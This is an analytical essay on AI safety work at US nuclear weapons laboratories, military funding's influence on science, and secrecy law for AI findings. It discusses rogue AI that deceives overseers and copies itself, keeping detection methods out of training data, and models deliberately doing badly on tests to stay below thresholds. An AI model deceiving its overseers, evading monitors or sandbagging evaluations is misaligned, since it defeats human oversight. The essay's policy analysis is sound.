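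NNSA and Anthropic had no public disagreement about the nuclear tests, but the president could still put the tests at risk because of the dispute over how the military uses AI. Any safety program that depends on a company's cooperation with the government could face the same risk.

### Robustness, interpretability and alignment

Livermore appears to publish the most general AI safety research of the three laboratories, much of it with university co-authors. A 2024 study by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, which is public and has no connection to weapons, tested image classifiers against attacks that make tiny changes to pictures. Their best model labeled 74 percent of the attacked images correctly, about three percentage points better than the previous record. They estimated that larger models and more data would raise this to at most about 90 percent. People did no better on the attacked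 images, because some of the changes had altered what the picture showed.

Livermore researchers also helped test how compressing a language model to make it cheaper to run affects its trustworthiness. Storing each weight in four bits did little harm, but storing it in three bits or deleting half of the weights did a lot. This matters because a company may test the full model for safety and then release a compressed one. In 2025 Bartoldson and others published a faster way to train language models by trial and error. They tried it on several tasks, including automatically searching for prompts that make another model misbehave. The method can also make models more capable, so it only partly counts as safety research.

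In 2025, Minh Vu and colleagues at Los Alamos published a method for detecting attacks on models that handle both images and text. Such a model represents a picture and its caption as points in the same mathematical space. The researchers found that attacks measurably change the shape of the cloud of points. Sandia has long published on how far engineers can trust computer simulations, and has extended some of this work to machine learning. It seems to have published less on the safety of general-purpose models.

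The three laboratories do a modest amount of AI safety work for their size, and most of it concerns robustness. Their interpretability research is often meant to explain scientific predictions, such as a model's prediction that a material will fail. Public research on models that deceive their operators or resist shutdown is hard to find at any of the three, though they may do some work on these problems in secret.

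Livermore mostly presents AI safety as a way to make AI reliable enough for national-security work where mistakes could do serious harm, which helps explain the pattern. Robustness fits this aim well, since an attacker might try to fool any system that the laboratory builds. Robustness is also an older field than research on deception, and the laboratories already had people who knew it, so the choice of topics doesn't by itself show that sponsors have steered the research.

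At least one Livermore project, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, had a sponsor outside NNSA. SC Media reports that the laboratory built it with the Energy Department's cybersecurity office, mainly for utilities, grid operators and their suppliers. The testbed attacks models that users upload and measures how easily an attacker could manipulate them or extract information. The project shows that a civilian office with a practical need can get safety work done at a weapons laboratory.

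### AI outside human control

Some people at Los Alamos take the possibility of uncontrolled AI seriously. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) discusses it as part of a larger argument about defense. Generous and Cook work at the laboratory, and Pruet is a guest scientist there. The laboratory's National Security AI Office helped pay for the paper.

Their main argument is that AI could make science advance faster than defense planners expect. The United States plans submarines and missiles decades ahead, assuming that science will advance at a fairly predictable rate. AI has already broken this assumption in some fields. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the structures of the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. They calculate that, at that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match the accuracy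 of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system. If a rival made a similar jump in weapons technology, American defenses could become obsolete before the military had finished building them.

The authors also think that AI lowers the cost of looking for breakthroughs. They imagine six mathematicians looking for a new way to break codes, who might spend perhaps a million dollars to produce one promising idea. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. If each AI attempt costs 30 cents, it is equally good value with only about one three-millionth of the human team's chance of success. This works only if answers are cheap to check and the attempts differ enough from each other, since a thousand versions of the same bad idea would all fail.

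They conclude from this that the laboratories should try such searches themselves, on a large scale, to find out what a rival could discover. They propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computer system on which AI agents would look for threats and develop defenses. It would be partly a testing program and partly a weapons research program. They acknowledge that developing many new ways to retaliate could start a destabilizing arms race.

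Generous and colleagues treat a "rogue AI" as a new kind of adversary. They cite research showing that models can deceive the people who oversee them, and they worry about models that could copy themselves to other computers. Deterrence works by threatening something that the adversary values, and an uncontrolled AI might not fear punishment or even understand the threat. The authors make three recommendations, all of which they think would need legislation:

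- Monitor for dangerous behavior, and study rogue AI in realistic conditions on a computer cut off from outside networks.
- Stop giving AI models information about how people plan to detect and stop them.
- Prepare teams and equipment to respond if a malicious AI escapes human control.

The isolated computer would suit a weapons laboratory, which already has secure buildings and staff used to working on closed networks. It would also allow experiments too reckless for an ordinary university network. The paper lists three things the NNSA laboratories can do now: provide better warnings about future threats, build the AI factory, and use AI more widely in their own work. The isolated computer is not on the list, perhaps because it would need legislation. If the laboratories followed the list, they would expand defense research first and study uncontrolled AI later.

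The recommendation on secrecy is a harder problem for open safety research. Developers train models on public text, including papers about how to catch models misbehaving, so a paper on the probe could teach a future model what the probe looks for. The paper that recommends secrecy compares this to giving an adversary your war plans. If the comparison is right, there is a safety reason to keep some research secret that is unrelated to nuclear weapons.

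Secrecy would have a serious drawback, though, because outside researchers find many of the faults in such methods. Developers could instead leave sensitive papers out of their training data, and people could still read them. This would protect the research only partly, since a model with internet access could still look the papers up, and developers in other countries might not cooperate.

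## Does military funding change what scientists study and conclude?

It is hard to tell whether Livermore's robustness research reflects what its sponsors need or what its staff already knew how to do. Historians face the same difficulty with American physics after the Second World War, when defense agencies paid for nearly all basic research in the field. They have good evidence that military money changed which questions scientists studied, but little evidence that it led them to false conclusions.

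### Forman and Kevles on Cold War physics

*Behind Quantum Electronics*, a 1987 article by the historian of physics Paul Forman, started the modern dispute over how military funding affects science. According to a lecture on the article by the historian David Kaiser (2020), Forman found that US spending on basic physics grew 25-fold over about 15 years, starting just before World War II. Defense-related agencies supplied 96 percent of the money in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, even though the civilian National Science Foundation had opened in between.

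These figures count the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Energy Department, as a defense agency. The commission ran the nuclear weapons complex, but it was nominally civilian and also paid for particle accelerators. Counting the accelerators as civilian science would lower the military share. Livermore's "weapons activities" account raises the same classification problem today.

The armed services wanted better radar, communications and navigation, and many physicists had learned microwave techniques on wartime radar projects. After the war they applied these techniques to atoms and molecules, which led to atomic clocks and eventually lasers. Forman argued that this work drew American physics toward techniques and devices and away from a deeper understanding of nature. According to Hashimoto (1998), in *Science after 1940*, Forman cited a comparison of atomic physics in America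 and Europe, which found the Americans more pragmatic and more interested in instruments. Physicists thought they were still in charge because they chose their own problems, but in Forman's view the military had already decided which kinds of problem would get funding.

The European comparison is useful but not decisive, because European laboratories had less money for instruments after the war and American physicists may already have been more practical.

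Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), agreed that defense agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but pointed out that physics flourished under them. Particle physics grew along with fields of obvious military use, such as microelectronics. Scientists and the military influenced each other. Scientists gained access to the White House in 1951 and helped speed up the missile program, and the military wanted some things because physicists had suggested them.

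Kevles also doubted that there had ever been a "true" physics for the military to distort. Fluid mechanics, for example, has long drawn on the problems of ships and aircraft. If practical needs have always shaped much of physics, a historian who calls postwar physics distorted has to say what undistorted physics would have looked like.

Some physicists kept well away from weapons while taking the Atomic Energy Commission's money. Robert Wilson led a division of the wartime bomb project and later gave up his security clearance. Martin's *On Monuments and Scientific Revolutions* describes Wilson's 1969 testimony to Congress about a $250 million accelerator, now Fermilab. Wilson said it had nothing to do directly with defending the country "except to make it worth defending", and the accelerator still got its funding. Joan Lisa Bromberg's *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold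 War America* (2006) examines quantum electronics, Forman's specialty. Bromberg found that the same physicists worked on military devices and on the foundations of physics, and that for one of them, Marlan Scully, the two kinds of work helped each other.

A few careers can't show what happened to the field as a whole, though. Kevles argues well against the word "distortion", but his argument is much weaker against the claim that the money changed the direction of physics, since he accepts that physics became part of a national-security research network. An AI safety program would be easier to judge than physics, because anyone could compare its work with its stated purpose.

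The historian Roger Geiger made a more practical objection, and Hashimoto finds it more apt. Some military money bought specific technologies, but some supported universities generally. Project THEMIS, for instance, spread $94 million over 82 institutions between 1967 and 1971. Geiger argued that university research would have been far smaller without defense money, and that this would have been a greater distortion. The same could be true of AI safety research if the alternative to NNSA money is no money, but not if a civilian agency would otherwise have paid for it.

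### How a sponsor steers without giving orders

Forman's critics often point out that nobody told the physicists what to do. Glantz and Albers (1974), in *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, show why this matters less than it seems. With other investigators, they examined all 111 Defense Department contracts active at Stanford on one day in February 1971, worth $14.1 million. Although they opposed military influence on universities, they found that the researchers worked objectively and did not see their projects as closely tied to the military's immediate problems.

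The department did not need to give orders because it could choose which proposals to fund. It received four to ten times as many as it could afford, most of them unsolicited. Each proposal needed approval from both outside referees, who judged its scientific merit, and scientists at a military laboratory, who judged whether the result would help their own work.

A simple model shows how much this can do. Suppose that 40 percent of the good proposals in a field are useful to the military, that the military funds only those, and that other sponsors don't care either way. If the military supplies a share *s* of the money, the share of funded work that is useful to it will be

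*s* + 0.4 × (1 − *s*)

If the military provides a tenth of the money in this model, the share of funded research that is useful to it rises from 40 to 46 percent. If it provides 96 percent, as in 1949, the share rises to about 98 percent. This happens even though every researcher chooses a topic freely. Real sponsors select less strictly for usefulness, which would make the shift smaller, but real researchers also notice which proposals win funding and adjust their next ones, which would make it larger.

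The sponsor and the researcher may want different things from the same project. The Navy paid for a superconducting particle accelerator at Stanford because it was interested in the refrigeration, which could lead to more compact radar and electronic warfare equipment. The Army, in its file, linked a study of semiconductors to night-vision devices, but the researcher protested that there was no connection.

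Briscoe, an oceanographer who later funded research at the Office of Naval Research, had a similar experience at Woods Hole, a research institution in Massachusetts. In the early 1970s he came across a Navy document describing the military relevance of his group's work. He says officials who wanted to fund the scientists' proposals had made it up entirely. Glantz and Albers treat such documents as evidence of a plan, while Briscoe considers them a helpful fiction. The documents alone can't settle this, because an official would write much the same thing in either case.

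The officials needed those sentences because of the Mansfield Amendment, part of the law authorizing military research for fiscal year 1970. It required every project to have a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Glantz and Albers saw little change at Stanford, where most contracts already met this requirement, and Briscoe saw little at the Navy. The December 2025 law similarly limits NNSA's AI funding to nuclear security missions. If it works the same way, most existing projects will continue because they already fit those missions or can be described as fitting them, but a new study of AI office assistants would be harder to justify.

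### The Navy and the ocean

In *Science on a Mission* (2020), the historian Naomi Oreskes studied American oceanography. Before the Second World War, American oceanographers had little money and mostly worked in shallow coastal water. The Navy then needed to know how sound travels underwater and what the deep seafloor looks like, and it became the field's main funder for decades.

Navy funding produced a lot of good oceanography. Sonar operators had trouble with the thermocline, a layer in which the temperature changes quickly with depth. The Navy paid oceanographers to study it, and their work led to an important model of how deep water circulates. The Navy also paid for Alvin, a small research submarine, with underwater warfare and salvage in mind. Scientists later used Alvin to explore hot springs on the seafloor, where communities of animals live on chemical energy instead of sunlight.

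Marine biology did much worse under Navy funding. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* recounts that Frederick Aldrich proposed using the submersible Alvin to look for giant squid in 1965, when sea life was not a priority for the Navy. There was also little research on how the Navy's technology affected marine animals. In the 1990s, oceanographers wanted to measure ocean warming by timing loud pulses of sound over long distances, but biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might harm whales and other mammals. The objection surprised the oceanographers, and according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* (2022), they had no credible evidence to answer it. Oreskes also argues that Navy funding made the field slow to take up climate change.

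Briscoe's review of the book is hostile. He says that Oreskes found no example of a tainted result, and that the Navy's policy was to find the best scientists and let them do what they wanted. He argues that the lack of funding for a search for squid proves little, because no sponsor can fund everything. He also objects to her closing evidence, a 1959 letter in which the director of Woods Hole wrote that military projects had influenced the direction of research there. Briscoe says the director had a reason to write this because he was asking the National Science Foundation for money at the time.

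These are fair points, and Briscoe knew many of the people involved. But he also says the Navy narrowed its choices to broad areas such as physical oceanography and geophysics. That would be enough to leave marine biology short of money, however much freedom physical oceanographers had.

Scientists' memories of their own freedom are also limited evidence. In a 2023 review of Oreskes's book, also titled *Science on a Mission*, the philosophers Watkins and Ohnesorge highlight her finding that oceanographers later played down the military reasons for their work. Some may have fooled themselves, and others shared the Navy's anti-communism and so didn't notice its priorities as a constraint. Oreskes's evidence has a gap too, because she worked from archives, declassified papers and public accounts. She chose not to seek a security clearance, which would have allowed the military to review and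 censor her book.

The book comes closest to showing a distorted conclusion in the case of Charles Hollister, a senior administrator at Woods Hole. He kept promoting burying nuclear waste under the seabed despite evidence that it might be unsafe, and Oreskes connects this to his hopes for influence and funding. Briscoe notes that the money was not military and suggests that Hollister may just have disliked admitting he was wrong.

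### When the sponsor cares about the answer

A sponsor is more likely to affect conclusions when it wants a particular answer. In the 1960s the Defense Department's Project Hindsight traced the origins of a number of weapons and found that basic research had contributed very little. A second study, TRACES, found that basic research had contributed much more. Hashimoto attributes the difference to what the clients wanted, since some defense officials disliked spending money on basic research. The time span also mattered, because basic research can take decades to become useful, and Hindsight looked back about 20 years while TRACES looked back about 50. A client could get the answer it preferred through the choice of time span, without anyone falsifying anything.

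An AI laboratory could do the same. A model that seems harmless when it has ten minutes to help with a weapons problem may not seem harmless when it has a week.

However, sponsors don't always get the answers they want. *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* (Heyck and Kaiser, 2010) cites a military-funded project that interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe.

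### How weapons scientists come to share the mission

These historians mostly studied universities and civilian research institutions. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, studied Livermore in the 1980s and published *Nuclear Rites* in 1996. He found that the weapons scientists included liberals and churchgoers as well as conservatives. Many had no special enthusiasm for weapons and had come for the interesting problems and good equipment.

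Gusterson describes how most new employees gradually came to take for granted that the weapons prevented war and that working on them was ethical. They first waited for a clearance while investigators looked into their private lives. Once they had it, they couldn't discuss their work at home, so only their colleagues understood what they did. Young designers took on larger parts of nuclear tests, and a successful test raised their standing. Gusterson compares this process to initiation rites in other societies.

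It is hard to say how much of this was persuasion, because people who objected to weapons may never have applied, or may have left. The tests ended in 1992, and an AI safety group wouldn't have taken part in them anyway. But its members might still need clearances and would eat lunch with people who worry about foreign weapons. After a few years they might sincerely believe that hidden abilities in foreign models matter more than deception by AI office assistants. They could be right, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether the evidence or the surroundings had changed their minds.

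### Safety language and military AI

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, raise a different concern, that the meaning of "safety" is changing. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering without its standards, and that this helps the military adopt AI systems it would otherwise reject.

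Khlaaf and Myers West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, engineers should estimate a risk and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. No government has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that developers have relied on their own judgment instead, and that they justify taking more risk by citing a race with China.

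A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The safety limit is set first, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework departs from this meaning by using a safety case to help set the limit. They also object to general tests of what a model can do. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general.

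Engineers grade some safety systems by how often they fail when needed. The lowest grade allows failure 1 to 10 percent of the time, and the highest allows at most 0.01 percent. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic developed with NNSA missed 5.2 percent of the dangerous prompts in its test, which would put it in the lowest grade. The test was also too small to establish a much better grade. If a system passes all *n* trials, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A perfect score on about 219 dangerous prompts would show only that the rate was below about 1.4 percent. Showing a rate below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 prompts. The comparison is a little unfair to the classifier, which is only one safeguard among several. But the test may also understate how often the classifier would fail in use, because real attackers look for the prompts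 it misses.

Khlaaf and Myers West are persuasive about the definitions but have less evidence about the effects. They cite a Pentagon task force on generative AI whose work led to a unit for rapid experimentation, and Israeli targeting systems that they consider badly undertested. Neither case shows that an army bought something it would have turned down without the language of AI safety. They also call the risk of models undermining their own safeguards speculative, but that view is harder to accept now that AI agents have broken into public websites.

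Supporters of testing at the weapons laboratories can reply that the dangers are real and that the laboratories check their work unusually strictly. Weapons scientists estimate the margin between how a component should perform and the point at which it would fail, then check that this margin is larger than their uncertainty. Los Alamos and Livermore also review each other's designs. Few AI developers do anything as demanding. Khlaaf and Myers West also praise the safety standards that came out of nuclear and military engineering, so they may agree with the laboratories' supporters on this point more than it seems.

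The laboratories might not review AI the way they review warheads. A warhead design changes slowly enough for years of review, but a new AI model may arrive every few months. The laboratories are also quickly adopting commercial models for their own research, so they would sometimes be testing products they already want to use.

### What it would take to measure the effect

Measuring the effect of military funding on AI safety research would require a comparison group. Suppose that in each of two similar sets of research groups, 30 percent of papers deal with deception. One set then takes NNSA money and the other takes civilian money. Three years later, the share has fallen to 12 percent in the NNSA set and 24 percent in the civilian set. The whole field has drifted away from the subject, so the researcher should subtract the civilian set's 6-point fall from the NNSA set's 18-point fall.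 The remaining 12 points are the estimated effect of NNSA funding.

This comparison works only if the two sets would otherwise have changed in the same way, and groups that apply to NNSA may already have been losing interest in studying deception. It would be better to compare proposals that narrowly won NNSA funding with those that narrowly missed it, because the applicants should be similar. That would also show what happened to the rejected proposals, which bears on Geiger's point that some research would not exist without defense money.

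Researchers would need a separate test of whether military funding changes conclusions. A defense-funded team and a civilian-funded team could test the same models, after each had written down its methods and its standard for a dangerous result. If the defense-funded team repeatedly found less danger than the civilian-funded team in models that its sponsor used, that would be much better evidence of bias than anything in the histories of physics or oceanography. The researchers would also need a count of classified reports by topic, because a group that had moved its deception research onto a classified network would otherwise appear to have stopped that research.

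## Can findings about AI become secret by law?

A finding about AI can become secret by law in two ways. If it contains nuclear weapons information, it may be Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret automatically. Otherwise an official can classify it if the government controls the information and its release could damage national security. General safety research like the probe study isn't Restricted Data, but an official might still classify it if a weapons laboratory did the work.

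### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this category broadly. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, it covers all information on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (plutonium and some forms of uranium), and on using that material to produce energy.

The definition excludes anything the government has declassified, but it has no exception for what a private person works out from public sources. Such information is therefore "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A student who worked out a real warhead design would hold classified information before any official knew about it. A 1980 law on classified evidence in trials fits this reading. It defines classified information as whatever the government has determined to need protection "and any restricted data", which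 suggests that Restricted Data needs no such determination.

The department's current regulations, published online in the eCFR, are more cautious about classifying information. The department's director of classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data. To qualify, the information must fit the definition, and its release must be reasonably likely to cause undue risk to national security. The director considers how widely known the information is, whether it would help a foreign government or terrorists, and whether publication would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director can't classify it.

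The rules are stricter still for information that a private party produced without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, in writing, and the department must announce the decision publicly, though it needn't give details. The regulations therefore imply that the student's design isn't secret until a senior official classifies it, although the Act implies that it already is.

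Under the regulations, the director also presumes that detailed weapon designs are secret and that basic science, including mathematics, physics and engineering, is open. Officials may not classify information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

Declassification also requires a decision. The Act, as published on GovInfo, requires the Energy Department to keep Restricted Data under continuous review and to release whatever it can without "undue risk to the common defense and security". The Defense Department must agree to the release of information mainly about the military use of weapons, and the president settles disagreements. The Energy Department reviews its classification guides at least every five years, and members of the public can propose topics for release. It has declassified large areas of research, including much of laser fusion.

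But Restricted Data is so sensitive that the government never declassifies it automatically, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). A leak doesn't declassify it either. People with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or comment on the accuracy of possible secrets they see in public. A weapons scientist who found a chatbot's bomb design on a public website couldn't say openly whether it was right.

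### Information that an official classifies

Most other national-security secrets come under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An official with the authority to classify must identify the damage that release could cause. The information must also concern one of the subjects listed in the order, such as intelligence, military plans, or the weaknesses of systems that matter to national security. The order doesn't allow officials to classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

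For information to be classified, the government must own it, control it, or have had it produced. This excludes most work that companies and universities fund themselves, but it includes work by a contractor running a national laboratory. Officials normally set a release date, often ten years away. Most records become public automatically after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption.

Even ten years would be far too long for most AI research.

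### The *Progressive* case

The only major court test of the born-secret doctrine came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all the information came from unclassified sources, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* In February the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine said it would publish anyway, and the government sued.

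Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on March 9 and suggested mediation at a hearing on March 26. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction. This was a prior restraint, an order that prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. Warren (1979) wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that he knew of no earlier order like it against a publication in the country's history.

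The government argued that public facts could become secret when a writer combined them. Warren didn't need to rely on this argument, because he found that the article contained important concepts missing from public sources. But he was sympathetic to it. Morland had needed skill to tell which facts mattered, and Warren recalled that the physicist G. I. Taylor had once calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph.

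Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but it might save a medium-sized country some time by helping it avoid dead ends. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, an error someone could later correct, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. This "disparity of risk" was central to his decision. He also saw no reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

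The magazine's best precedent was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren answered that the history described events at least three years old, that the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and that no specific law had covered it. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe the data will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

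A column in the New York Law Journal questioned whether "communicate" in the Act includes publishing. Other national-security laws usually distinguish between the two words, and the government had argued unsuccessfully in the Pentagon Papers case that they meant the same thing. Warren ruled that the Act's wording covered a magazine article. He added that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Act.

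In September 1979 a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter that revealed much of the same information, so the injunction no longer protected anything. The government dropped the case (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 without saying whether Warren was right (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and his decision doesn't bind other courts. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the doctrine.

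The uncertainty mostly helps outsiders like Morland. Weapons laboratory staff with clearances have agreed to protect secrets and to submit their writing for review. They can lose their clearances, and therefore their jobs, long before any court considers the First Amendment.

### How the law would apply to AI

The clearest case is a chatbot that gives a user an accurate, unpublished detail of a warhead design. The detail fits the definition of Restricted Data whether a person or a program wrote it. The House's ATOMIC Act counts a model's production of Restricted Data as a nuclear incident, which implies that models can produce it. If a chatbot gave such an answer on a weapons laboratory's computer, the laboratory would have to treat the answer as secret.

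At a company, the conflict between the Act and the regulations would matter. The model's answer would already be secret under the born-secret doctrine, but the regulations would require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to classify it. If the model had only combined public facts, the government would also have to argue that such a combination can be secret, a question Warren left unsettled. That question matters more now than it did in 1979, because Morland had to find the right facts and work out how they fit together, while a model might do this in minutes for anyone who asks.

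A company would also have trouble knowing that it had a secret, because its staff usually can't tell a correct design from a plausible wrong one, and the people who can aren't allowed to discuss it with them freely.

A test set is plainly covered if any of its correct answers are Restricted Data. The questions alone might be secret too, because a good question can reveal which details matter. The department also recognizes classification by compilation, in which individually harmless items become secret when combined. When NNSA helped Anthropic build its nuclear-misuse classifier, it dealt with this problem by writing a list of warning signs that it could share with the company.

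The test scores are harder to classify. Suppose a model answers 62 percent of 200 secret questions correctly. The score doesn't describe a weapon, so it's hard to call it Restricted Data. An official could still classify a score the government had produced, on the grounds that it would show a foreign government which model to use. But the company's customers and competitors have good reasons to know that the model is dangerous. The department could publish the overall score and keep the results for individual questions secret, though the overall score would still help an attacker choose a model.

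The most disputed case comes from interpretability research. Suppose a research group finds that a public model represents a piece of weapons knowledge along one direction in its thirtieth layer. When the group strengthens the activations in that direction, the model outputs the information. The result is a layer number and a list of numbers, neither of which describes a weapon by itself, so a researcher could reasonably argue that they aren't information about weapon design.

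The government could reply that anyone with a copy of the model could use those numbers to extract a design. The Act covers all data "concerning" weapon design, and the regulations tell the director to consider whether the information would help terrorists or foreign governments. But the director is also supposed to consider public benefits, and one benefit is that developers could use the same numbers to remove the knowledge from the model. A court could plausibly agree with either side.

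On a strict reading of the Act, if a public model contains Restricted Data, every copy of its weights might be secret, including those on thousands of private computers. The department would probably avoid that conclusion, since its rules discourage classifying widely known information in ways that make the classification system look foolish. But if a laboratory had trained a model on secret weapons records, it would almost certainly keep the weights secret, along with any probe that could reveal the records.

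A general method that contains no weapons information, such as the one in the probe study, is not Restricted Data. If a university developed such a method without government money, officials would have no ordinary way to classify it.

Officials would have a legal basis for classifying findings made at Livermore, because the laboratory produces the work for the government. If a probe failed on a model that NNSA uses to plan experiments, an official could classify the report because it describes a weakness in a national-security system. The laboratory could keep part of the finding public by describing the general fault without naming the systems that have it. This would work less well if NNSA's use of the model were already public, as Los Alamos's use of OpenAI's models is.

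Congress could pass a law that lets officials classify AI research done outside the government. Mark and Scher favor such a law and consider the Atomic Energy Act a useful precedent. But they expect that enforcing the new law would often require a prior restraint, and that courts would want proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated AI causing destruction on a scale comparable to a nuclear bomb's. AI agents have since broken into real computer systems, which gives the government more evidence, but most of that damage can be repaired.

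### What guidance the department has issued

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets rules for chatbots but doesn't settle the interpretability case. Employees who are unsure whether information is classified must ask a classification expert before entering it into an AI model. They must consider what their prompts reveal together as well as separately. If a model's output contains controlled information, they must follow the usual procedures for a data spill.

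These rules are sensible for office work, but the policy doesn't apply when someone uses AI for basic or applied research, or as part of a national-security system. It also leaves contractors, who employ nearly everyone at the weapons laboratories, under older rules. Those rules still require the laboratories to protect secrets but don't specify whether a direction inside a model counts as one.

The department may have answered this in its classification guides, which reviewers use to decide, topic by topic, what is secret. The public can't check, because the department limits even the unclassified guides to people who need to know what's in them. So a researcher deciding whether to move to Livermore can't find out how reviewers would treat her work.

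### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, shows how the government can make AI testing secret without the Atomic Energy Act. The order covers what AI models can do in cyberattacks, not nuclear weapons. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring these abilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The process was due by August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

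Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't authorize a licensing requirement. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers still can't opt out of NSA's assessment. Without a developer's help, though, NSA may have to wait until a model is available to customers.

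The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some results could reach people outside the government, but it doesn't require agencies to publish anything. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* asks who will learn the results of the evaluations and warns that the secrecy could undermine public trust.

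Mingyan Liu makes a more specific objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). NSA helps set the standard and also decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch the agency's mistakes. If NSA's test overlooks a common kind of attack, every model that relies on that attack will pass, and the agency will have no independent result that could reveal the error.

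Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centers such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The assessors would probably catch technical errors, but they would be much less independent of the government than of the AI companies, because the Defense Department sponsors these centers and NSA is part of the Defense Department.

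NSA has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models to do well on a published test, or to do badly on it to stay below the threshold. Hackers could use it as a list of promising attacks. These are much weaker reasons to keep secret what kinds of ability NSA tests for, or how often its results prove wrong.

### The companies' cryptography findings

AI companies can also keep findings secret without a legal order. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports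 that they will not publish their methods.

The Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover cryptography, and officials can't ordinarily classify what a company discovers on its own. According to the statement, the companies made the decision themselves, with government advice. Once the government had the information, however, Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The British agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but wouldn't name the affected algorithms.

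Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company therefore published its methods when nobody was at immediate risk and withheld them when some systems in use had the fault. The distinction is reasonable, and cryptographers have often given users time to fix a problem before explaining it.

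*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the partial secrecy led to a week of conflicting warnings, which rattled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements. Outside cryptographers could have judged the danger sooner if they had known which algorithms were affected, but naming the algorithms would also have shown attackers where to look.

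Voluntary secrecy can end sooner than classification because the companies can publish whenever they choose. It also has fewer rules. Nobody outside the companies has a formal right to challenge a decision to withhold a finding, and no regulation forbids withholding one because it is embarrassing.

### What secrecy costs research

Some of the best evidence on the harms of secrecy comes from patents. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government made secret during the Second World War. A secrecy order stopped the patent office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. Many of the orders covered radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

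Gross found that the orders reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones. They also made it harder to turn the inventions into products. But the program seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

The government didn't choose these inventions at random, which makes the harm from secrecy difficult to measure. Some were probably useful only in war, so other inventors might have ignored them in peacetime anyway, which would make secrecy look more harmful than it was. But officials also tended to choose important inventions, which other inventors would have been especially likely to build on, and this would make secrecy look less harmful than it was.

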